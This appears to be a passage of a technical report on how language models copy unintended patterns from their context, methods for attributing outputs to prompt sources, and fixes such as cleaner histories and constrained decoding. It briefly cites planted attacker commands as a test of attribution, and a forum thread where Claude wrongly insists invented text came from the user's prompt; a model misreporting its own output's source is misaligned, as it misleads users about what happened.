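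Any fixed threshold will also miss copies that fall just below it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) looked for such near-copies in models trained against a test for verbatim copying. It used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of 20 settings, so they had not learned to evade the test by changing a few words.

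### Asking the model

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) suggests that asking a model where an odd word came from, though quicker, would produce unreliable answers. In the experiment, 19 open models answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model was tested on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement, and three language models judged the replies.

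The share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46% across models. Fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been switched, and no model exceeded 1.3%. Models that commented usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. When the software inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!"

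The test is hard because the replacements continued while the models were commenting. A model that tried to explain that "the" had become "lantern" could not write "the", and one reply reads "Lantern is replaced with lantern". A model could still say that something was changing its text, even though it was difficult to name the missing word.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token it writes. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an unaltered answer. The rise shows that the strange word disturbed the models' predictions, but it doesn't show that they had identified a replacement, because text that is derailed for any reason is harder to predict. The largest rise came from gpt-oss-20B, though only 13% of its replies mentioned an odd word.

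All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and most did not reason before answering. Cetoli also planted the words, whereas a model that copies chooses the words itself. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a frontier model could recognise its own copying, but they are consistent with Camassa and Shiller's finding that models are poor at predicting whether they will follow a pattern.

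### Comparing probabilities

With token probabilities, the tester no longer has to wait for the anomaly to occur. The software calculates how probable the suspect string $s$ is with the original example and with a matched one, and takes the difference of the logarithms:

$$\Delta = \log p(s \mid \text{original example}) - \log p(s \mid \text{matched example})$$

Suppose the string `, "status": "paid"` has a 30% probability of following the new total of 96.50 with the original demonstration, and a 0.2% probability with a demonstration that lacks the field. The original demonstration makes the string 150 times as likely, a difference of 5.0 in natural log probability. Finding this takes only two runs of the model, while counting outputs would take hundreds.

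A large difference can still be harmless if the string remains very unlikely with the original example. The method can also miss slightly altered copies, because a score for `status` doesn't include `Status` or `payment_status`.

To compare probabilities without already suspecting a particular source, one can remove each possible source from the prompt in turn and measure how much the response's log-probability drops. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) calls this drop the leave-one-out attribution. Measuring it for a hundred sources takes 101 runs of the model, one per source and one for the full prompt. *AttriBoT* makes this more than 300 times faster by reusing stored calculations, testing whole paragraphs before sentences, and replacing the large model with a small one from the same family.

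### Context attribution by random removal

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once. Their method estimates how much each part of the context contributed to a given response, in four steps:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make 32 altered versions of the context, each time keeping every source with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate the probability $p$ that the model would write the original response, and convert it to log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
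4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sources kept.

If $v_i$ is 1 when source $i$ is in the context and 0 when it is not, the linear model is:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the source's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero, which suits the usual case where only a few sources matter. This is why 32 versions can be enough even for a context of 98 sentences.

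Random removal handles a pair of examples that share a feature better than leave-one-out does. Suppose a slash has a probability of 90% if either of two demonstrations is present, and 10% if neither is. Removing only one leaves the probability at 90%, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Across all four combinations, the log-odds are higher by an average of 2.2 when a given demonstration is present, so the linear model gives each a weight of 2.2. Random removal fails when there are many duplicates. With ten such demonstrations, only about one random version of the prompt in 1,000 would omit them all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the linear model on a few versions that were not used to fit it.

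That check usually measures the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite across three models and three datasets. They point out that this measure favours ContextCite, because the method is fitted to predict the effects of random removals.

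Text planted by an attacker provides a more independent test of ContextCite, because the researchers know which source it should rank first. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, and in 90% and 85% of the attacks in two much smaller sets on Phi-3-mini.

In one of the failures, a planted command told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a pool player. The answer changed only slightly, and the command was not the highest-scoring source. A spurious example often changes just one field of a record, so its effect could be lost in the same way if the score covers the whole response. It is better to treat each demonstration as a source and calculate the scores for the suspect characters alone.

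Even then, the score can miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier output. In an example from the ContextCite paper, a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The score may not trace the age to any source, because the age follows from the model's previous sentence. In the invoice record, writing "14" settles the day-first order, so a score for the slash alone could be low. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by also measuring how earlier parts of the output affected later ones, then tracing the influence back to the prompt.

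### Cheaper and more exact versions

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the response, though the runs can happen in parallel. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which moves most of that computation to a single round of training. AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head when predicting the effect of removing a source. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one run, and the results are about as good as those from many random removals.

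Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a guarantee of accuracy. Their method turns attention to many tokens down by small random amounts, measures how sensitive the response is, and reconstructs the effect of removing each token. For a maximum error of $\varepsilon$, the number of model evaluations is proportional to:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

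The length of the prompt does not appear in this formula, so a long prompt needs no more evaluations than a short one. However, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations. The proof assumes that the joint effects of many tokens fade quickly enough, an assumption that Liaw and colleagues found plausible in tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model.

### When the model already knew the answer

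Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods on models before and after training them on some of the information in the context. Scores from the three methods that use the response's probability tended to fall after training. A model that has already learned a fact will give the right answer with or without the sentence that states it. When the researchers used the scores to guess whether a passage's content was also in the training data, the results were close to the 50% expected by chance.

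A passage in the prompt may get a low influence score if the model would have given the same output without it. Some researchers regard this as a failure, because a user who wants to verify an answer may lose the sentence that supports it. For finding the cause of a formatting error, however, a low score is often correct. If the model would have written slashes anyway, replacing an example that contains them won't help. But a low score doesn't show whether the model ignored the example or the example matched the format the model would usually use.

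### Searching for unknown patterns

All these methods need someone to notice the anomaly first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated that step for classifiers. The classifiers' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers often learn shortcuts for this task, such as treating "never" as a sign of contradiction.

UNMASK looks for such shortcuts and then tests whether the classifier uses them:

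1. A language model reads unlabelled samples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. Software runs the code on the dataset and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, provided the link also holds in data set aside for checking.
3. It checks whether the classifier overuses that label on texts where the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
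4. A language model edits the pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
5. If the probability of the label falls significantly across many edited texts, the classifier relies on the pattern.

A strong association in the data is weak evidence that a model uses it. One pattern combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high in the data when this pattern was present, but neither of two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on it. Of the ten patterns that reached the causal test, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. In film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect.

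An edit can produce a false positive by changing something else in the text. When several patterns occur together, UNMASK usually removes them all together. People checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label. UNMASK is likely to miss patterns of topic or style, because they are hard to express as a line of code.

Formatting patterns are easier to write as code, so the approach is promising for generated text. A language model could read invoice records and propose checks such as "the date contains a slash" or "the last line has no letters". Software could then compare how often each pattern occurs when the prompt contains the original demonstrations and when it contains the matched ones, and repeat the comparison on new invoices.

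UNMASK would need some changes to test for copying. It edits the text that the classifier labels, while a copying test has to edit the demonstration. A classifier also gives a probability for every label, while generated text usually has to be sampled many times. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on pairs of chatbot replies, one of which was preferred, and found patterns such as length and Markdown headers. They had no model to test there, so the causal half of the method has been tried only on classifiers.

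### Why high attention is not enough

With an open model, one can see how much attention each head paid to the demonstration while the model wrote the suspect token. High attention is a useful clue, but it shows only where a head took information from. The effect also depends on what the information was. Ignoring later layers, the amount that position $p$ adds to a token's logit through one head is:

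$$\alpha_p \,(u \cdot v_p)$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the attention weight, $v_p$ is the information the head takes from that position, and $u$ is the direction that raises the token's logit. If a head gives the word "paid" in the old record a weight of 0.8, but the product $u \cdot v_p$ is only 0.1, the logit rises by 0.08. Another position with a weight of only 0.1 but a product of 6 raises it by 0.6. The product can also be negative, as in copy-suppression heads, which attend to a repeated word and make it less likely.

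Averaging attention over all the heads doesn't solve the problem. It was nearly as good as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but much worse for Phi-3-mini. In one AT2 example, a model had to find the length of a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head attended to the three distances in the text, while others attended to unrelated words. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

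Another internal measure is the prefix-matching score, which is used to test for induction heads on a repeated random sequence. It is the share of a head's attention that, during the second copy, goes to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. The score describes the head's general behaviour, so it can't show that the head copied anything in a particular invoice. It also doesn't detect heads that copy without a matching cue.

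### Switching off parts of the network

Ablation is better evidence of cause. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes it as a test of whether a head or neuron is necessary for a behaviour. If switching off a few chosen heads removes the slashes, and switching off the same number of random heads does not, the chosen heads probably helped produce the slashes. Setting a head to zero can also damage the model in other ways, so the tester should check that the rest of the record is still correct.

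Ablation produces false negatives when the network carries the same information by more than one route. Yu, Xing and colleagues (*The Attribution Blind Spot*, 2026) studied an internal signal that differs between familiar and unfamiliar documents. Adding noise to a single late layer of Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected the signal, but adding it to seven late layers together weakened it about 20 times as much. Replacing the internal state at only the last token also had almost no effect, and they attribute this to later layers recovering the information from elsewhere.

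### Reading the source from internal states

Researchers have also trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the source of an answer from a model's internal state. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built prompts in which the model could find a name either only in the context or only in its memory. Their best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached about 0.66, so the wording revealed the source only in part.

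Yu and colleagues compared a model's internal states with and without a document in the context. They could usually use the difference to tell documents that were probably in the training data from newer ones, while methods based on the documents' probabilities were only slightly better than guessing. They stress that this result does not prove which source a particular output used. Neither study involved formatting, and a probe that separates context from memory can't identify which of several demonstrations was responsible.

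Attribution graphs give more detail by showing how much each feature, a pattern of activity that people can often interpret, contributes to later features and to the final logits. To calculate these contributions, the method first replaces parts of the network with a simpler substitute made of features, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) lists open tools for this, including circuit-tracer, which calculates the graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website that displays them for selected models.

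These graphs hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt. A graph might therefore show that information about the slash moved from the demonstration to the new date, but not why a head attended to the demonstration, which is a large part of the explanation for a copying error.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps only the features that together explain 80% of the effect on the output, so an influence spread over many weak features could also be lost. Interpreting the features takes people a long time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini for much of this work, but tests this approach on only one model and a limited set of tasks.

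### Anomalies with another source

Before looking inside the network, it is worth ruling out simpler explanations:

| Possible source | What to check |
|---|---|
| Training data | Does the anomaly remain with a matched example, or with none? |
| Random sampling | Does it come and go when the same prompt runs many times? |
| A faulty parser | Is the raw output correct before any software processes it? |
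| Hidden context | Does the full log contain a system prompt, saved memory or tool result with the same text? |

These sources can combine with copying. An example may make slashes more likely, while sampling determines which records have them. Checking the parser should come first because it takes the least work. Cheng and colleagues corrected scoring software that had been marking right answers wrong, an error that no test of the model would have revealed.

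It can be difficult to tell whether a model has copied from its context. For example, in July 2026, users in a forum thread called *Opus 5 Glitch Text* described sending Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, a very short prompt that referred to text "below" but included none. Claude often responded with invented text in the style of a user's message, such as a conversation with a chatbot about a family conflict. When asked about it, Claude consistently said the text had come from the user's prompt.

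The thread is a fair example of an anomaly not copied from the visible prompt, since the prompt did not contain the text. It is weaker evidence for any particular alternative, because nobody tested the proposed explanations against one another. The original poster first suspected a leak of other people's prompts, then decided that Claude was completing an unfinished prompt. Others suggested confusion about who was speaking, or a late stage of training.

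The prompt still had some influence, because asking for a "math proof" or a "story" below changed the kind of text Claude invented. Chance or differences in set-up also mattered. One user got the effect about 70% of the time, while another failed more than 30 times in the Claude app but succeeded through the API. A better test would use the API with a fixed system prompt and compare several hundred runs of the original prompt with runs of an equally short prompt that doesn't mention any text below.

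## Where do stray examples come from in deployed systems, and what reduces the errors?

In a deployed product, software writes most of the context, and the user sees little of it. Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a virtual computer, makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task and reads about 100 tokens for every one it writes, according to one of its developers (Ji, 2025, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*). Much of that input is a record of what the agent has already done, and any part of it can act as an example for the model to copy.

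### Sources of accidental examples

Some stray examples come from samples that people wrote deliberately to guide the model. Discourse, a program for running forums, lets administrators write sample replies for a language model that sorts posts. According to the support thread *AI triage examples not sent properly?*, Discourse sends these samples to the model as earlier turns of a conversation, so each one has to look exactly like the reply the administrator wants. If the right reply is a tool call, a sample that describes the call in words shows the model the wrong format.

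A model's own replies can override an instruction in the same way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step before every answer in a long conversation. When the software kept only the answers in the history, the models stopped reasoning after a few turns, although the instruction was still there. The researchers had to put the reasoning back into the history, which made the context much longer. They don't report how often the models stopped reasoning.

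Ji found that if the software removes a tool mid-task, earlier calls to it remain in the history and may lead the model to invent actions or break the required schema. Manus therefore keeps every tool in the prompt and blocks the model from calling the unwanted ones as it writes.

Users and their files also add stray text to the prompt. Roo Code's *Context poisoning*, a documentation page for the coding agent, lists outdated code comments and pasted logs with hidden control characters as causes of lasting confusion. IBM's *Context poisoning*, a help page for its coding assistant Bob, advises users to paste only the log lines the assistant needs.

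The evidence on retrieved documents comes from experiments rather than deployed products. In tests by Chatziveroglou and colleagues, models continued in the style of the encyclopedia pages they had been given. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B copied the style of field names in a tool result.

### How one error leads to the next

The best measurement of how a model's errors affect its later replies comes from a simple adding task. Sinha's team gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, such as 88 for "alarm" and −31 for "coach". At each turn the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. The score depends on the change from one total to the next, so an error carried over from an earlier total does not directly lower it.

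The model's accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced its earlier answers with ones they had written, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The model was less accurate when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the planted answers were right, so conversation length was no longer a problem. They still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

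Most of the mistakes were wrong totals in the right format. Each wrong total was a new number, so exact copying can't explain the effect. The model might instead infer from its context that it is writing a document with many mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that they may benefit because the software deletes their reasoning after each turn. The models' reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers.

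The researchers then looked for the same effect in published records of failed agent tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled self-conditioning. They based these figures on descriptions of the failures, and nobody tested whether removing the early errors would have prevented the later ones.

Suppose a model processes 100 invoices in one conversation. It writes a malformed record 1% of the time while the history is clean, and 20% of the time once the history contains a malformed record. The chance of at least one malformed record is 63%, and the average number is about eight. If the software removed each malformed record from the history before the next invoice, the average would be one.

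### Reports of errors that recur

Developers and users describe the same pattern in working products, but mostly don't report how often it occurs. Ji writes that when Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because the context was full of them, and that this repetition sometimes led to invented content.

edhiblemeer, in *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls*, describes long sessions in Japanese with Anthropic's coding agent. The tags that open a tool call turned into stray words such as "count", and the arguments appeared in the chat as ordinary text. Once this had started, every later call was broken too. Returning to an earlier point in the session or replacing the history with a summary stopped it, and restoring the full history brought it back. That is roughly the right test for copying, but the post gives no number of trials.

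*Cluster 12 Tool Call Parsing Diagnostic*, a guide to failed tool calls in the same product, lists imitation of earlier malformed calls as one of four possible causes. Another is that the call worked but the program reported a failure. A third is a fault in how the software combines reasoning with tool calls, which the user can check for by turning reasoning off.

In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) investigated a case that looks like copying but probably has a different main cause. Pi, another coding agent, has an edit tool that accepts a list of edits, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were adding invented fields to their calls, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. In the calls he inspected, the edits themselves were correct.

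The field names varied widely, so the model can't have been repeating a single earlier mistake. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained these models with Claude Code, whose editing tool has an optional extra field and whose software silently discards unrecognised fields. A model trained that way could learn to include an extra field and would not be penalised for inventing one.

The session history still contributed to the errors. Opus 4.8 made the error in about 20% of attempts to continue one user's session, but Ronacher could not reproduce it with a single new request. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate.

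### Valid output with a copied decision

In September 2026, a developer reported a possible case of copying that no format check could catch (*Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a post on Google's developer forum). An assistant had to decide whether to save a note, and reply in JSON with its reasoning and either the name of the saving tool or `null`. The developer ran each version of the prompt eight times:

| Context | Gemini 3.5 Flash saved | Gemini 3.8 Flash saved |
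|---|---|---|
| Short research findings | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| A log of the assistant's reflections | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| The same log, with instructions that encouraged saving | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The log contained sentences such as "I will watch over them quietly from here this afternoon." In the original Japanese product, removing the assistant's earlier reasoning raised saves from 0 to 6 out of 8, which is unlikely to be chance. The developer concluded that the model was imitating its own earlier pattern of not sharing things.

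The English test in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The developer says the second prompt added the log to the findings, but in the published script, the second prompt replaces the findings. The original findings are about writing a song, which the user had once said they wanted to do, while the replacements are memories of old cycling trips, so there was less reason to save a note. The Japanese results don't obviously have this problem, but the post includes no script for them.

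### Choosing better examples

*It Copies Everything* (Bryson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation recommends three to five relevant, diverse examples, each in its own tag, and warns about unintended patterns. Bryson illustrates the advice with a program that sorts messages to a support desk. In one example, a customer mentions a card renewal but needs help because they are locked out, so the correct label is "account". Without that example, he argues, the model could learn to choose the first topic in the message. He says he hasn't measured whether models also copy an example's length, tone and formatting.

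Diverse examples help the model distinguish the intended features from the accidental ones. In the invoice prompt, the examples should have different suppliers, amounts, months and page layouts, but every record should have the same three fields and a year-first date. One invoice could have a "Paid" stamp while its record has no `status` field. This would show the model to ignore the stamp, much as the sample problem about apples and peaches showed models how to ignore an irrelevant sentence. Diverse examples do make the prompt longer, and writing them takes work.

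Ji applies the same idea to an agent's history. To stop Manus from falling into a repetitive pattern, the software makes small changes to the wording, order and layout of the recorded actions and results. Ji gives no measurements of the effect. The method suits some tasks better than others. If the history consists of finished invoice records, for example, varying their layout would teach the model the inconsistent formatting that the company wants to avoid.

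A company can also drop the examples. The reply in the Discourse thread recommends this for simple tasks, since a current model should need only a clear instruction. In earlier experiments, a detailed instruction often worked as well as examples that mainly showed the format. But a demonstration clearly helped with the Spanish electricity bills, so the company should test its own prompt with and without examples.

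### Marking text as an example

Tags mark where an example starts and ends, and they add only a few tokens. A label with an instruction not to copy the text is less reliable. CoClaw (2026), a help site for the agent program OpenClaw, describes a fault in which users receive the program's internal notes as replies. The notes record tool calls by a different model, and each ends with "Do not mimic this format - use proper function calling."

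The site blames the leaks on models that don't use the tool interface reliably, and it recommends switching models. It doesn't report how often the label works, so the leaks show only that the label can fail. Such leaks are expected under token reinforcement, because a warning puts the unwanted text into the context regardless of what the warning says about it.

It is probably safer to store old calls in the same structure that the model should use for new ones. The Kimi developer platform's documentation recommends something similar when a model keeps making the same call, which is to check first that the history contains each of the model's messages exactly as the model wrote it and that each tool result has the same identifier as its call.

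### Cleaning the history

If malformed output can become an example, one remedy is to remove it from the conversation. Sinha and colleagues tested a broader version of this on Gemma 3 12B. They removed all but the most recent turns, whether or not the older ones contained errors. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model remained accurate. This works in their adding task because the model needs only the last total and the new number.

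Invoices are even easier to handle because no record depends on another. The company can start a new conversation for each invoice, so the model has no earlier record to copy. An agent working on a large program can't discard its history as freely.

Removing only the faulty messages loses less information than discarding the whole history. CodeBuddy, a coding agent, used to leave a message in the history each time it asked the model to retry a malformed call, then send that message again in every later turn. Version 2.63.1 deletes these messages automatically. IBM recommends starting a new task, because the faulty history otherwise remains and can bring the problem back. Roo Code warns that repeating clean instructions in the same conversation helps only briefly.

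Ji gives the opposite advice about failed actions. In his experience, an agent that can see a failed action and its error message is less likely to repeat it, so Manus leaves both in the context. This conflicts with Gumaan's measurements, in which a failed call became more probable after it appeared in the context. But Gumaan tested small models, and Manus runs on some of the strongest available.

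The two kinds of failure may also need different treatment. If a file doesn't exist, the agent needs to know that it already tried to open that file, but it learns almost nothing useful from seeing a call with a missing brace. One compromise would be to replace a malformed call with a short description of the error, which keeps the information but removes the text that the model might copy.

Editing the history can make the next request more expensive. Model providers store their calculations for text they have already processed and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. If one token changes, everything after it must be processed again at full price. In 2025, Claude Sonnet input cost $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3 per million uncached tokens. Removing a faulty call followed by 40,000 tokens would therefore raise the cost of processing those tokens in the next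 request from about 1 cent to 12 cents. If the software removes the call immediately, few tokens follow it, and the extra cost is close to zero.

### Checking the output and retrying

Most systems check the output with a program and ask the model to try again if the check fails. If each attempt fails 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts in a row will all fail only 0.8% of the time. But attempts are often not independent. Anything in the conversation history that caused the first error will still be there on the second attempt, and the failed output may have been added to the history too. If the software always picks the most probable token and resends exactly the same prompt, the result should also be the same.

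An *Incident Report* about Google's command-line agent describes a loop in which the agent acknowledged its mistake, planned a correction, and then produced the same malformed JSON. A retry is therefore more likely to work if the software first removes the failed attempt.

Asking the model to check its own work was less successful in the adding task. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

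A program can check some of the content as well as the format. For example, it can check that the invoice number in each record appears in the text of the new invoice. The old number, 1874, would fail this check even though it is a valid number. The check takes very little computation, but it doesn't work for values that the model has to calculate or infer.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents a formatting error from occurring in the first place. It works like this:

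1. The developer supplies a schema, and software turns it into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters may come next.
2. Before each new token, the software finds every token in the vocabulary that the grammar allows at that position.
3. It masks the others by setting their logits to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
4. The software chooses among the remaining tokens, updates its place in the grammar and repeats the process.

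If $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probabilities are:

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i \, p_i}{\sum_j m_j \, p_j}$$

Suppose the model has just written the new total, 96.50. Following the old record, it gives a 70% probability to a comma, which would start the unwanted `status` field, and 30% to a closing brace. The schema allows only three fields and the record already has all three, so the software masks the comma, and the probability of the brace rises to 100%.

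Ronacher noticed that the invented fields in Pi appeared right after a long text, where the model had to choose between a comma and a closing brace. When he turned on Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to mask forbidden field names, the errors stopped in all his runs.

How much the mask prevents depends on how much the schema specifies:

| Constraint | Date with slashes | Extra `status` field | Old invoice number |
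|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid JSON | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Exactly three fields, with the date as any text | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Three fields, with a pattern for the date | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The faulty invoice record from the start of the report is valid JSON, so the weakest constraint would not change it. Even the strictest constraint in the table allows "1874", because it can specify the format of an invoice number but not which invoice the number belongs to. The old date would also pass if it were written year-first, as "2026-02-03".

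### When the mask makes things worse

A mask can also turn an obvious error into one that is harder to detect. Suppose the mask requires a date to have four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens. Because of the old record, the model gives "14" a probability of 73% as the first token of the date and "2026" 27%. The mask allows "14", since a four-digit number can start that way. The model's next token would most likely be a slash, but the mask forbids it, so the model has to add two more digits. The result might be "1403-20-26", which fits the pattern but isn't a valid date.

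Rejecting bad outputs and trying again would work better here. Suppose that without the mask, the model would follow "14" with digits only once in 1,000 times. A program that sampled without the mask and discarded every invalid date would need about four attempts on average, but 99.7% of the dates it accepted would start with "2026", compared with only 27% with the mask. A stricter pattern that requires the year to start with "20" would fix the problem by blocking "14" at the first step.

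Constrained decoding also has practical limits. Anthropic's strict mode rejects tool definitions that are too complex, and Ronacher presumes this is why Claude Code doesn't use it. Claude Code instead repairs tool calls after the model writes them, for example by accepting several names for the same field and deleting unknown fields. In the invoice task, deleting unknown fields would remove `status` but leave the slashes in the date.

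### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

Developers disagree about whether strict formats make a model's answers worse. Ronacher used to be more sceptical of strict tool calls because they might lower quality. He still thinks constrained decoding can make answers worse, but he now views it much more favourably because of the invented fields.

A strict format may do harm by leaving the model no space to work out the answer. Sinha's team tested this by giving models several words at once and asking for only the new total. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models could not reliably add more than six numbers this way. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, could add more than 100. The test used no mask, so the loss came from answering without written working.

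Qwen3-8B sometimes got around the restriction by writing its sums inside the answer tags, as in "39 + 51 = 90", which the researchers counted as a formatting error. A mask that allowed only a whole number would have made every reply valid, but it would also have removed the working and might have made the totals less accurate.

Software can avoid this by letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models can write a marker to show that JSON comes next, and the software can start masking at that marker. Another method is to reserve the record's first field for reasoning.

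The note-saving assistant had a reasoning field, but what the model wrote there did not always determine what it did. In one reply from the Japanese product, the model wrote that it would like to put something in its notebook and then chose `null`. When the developer replaced the JSON schema with Google's standard tool-calling interface, the model began to save notes again. This suggests the required format affected the decision, but the change also removed the reasoning field. A clearer test would turn the mask on and off while keeping the prompt and the space for reasoning the same.
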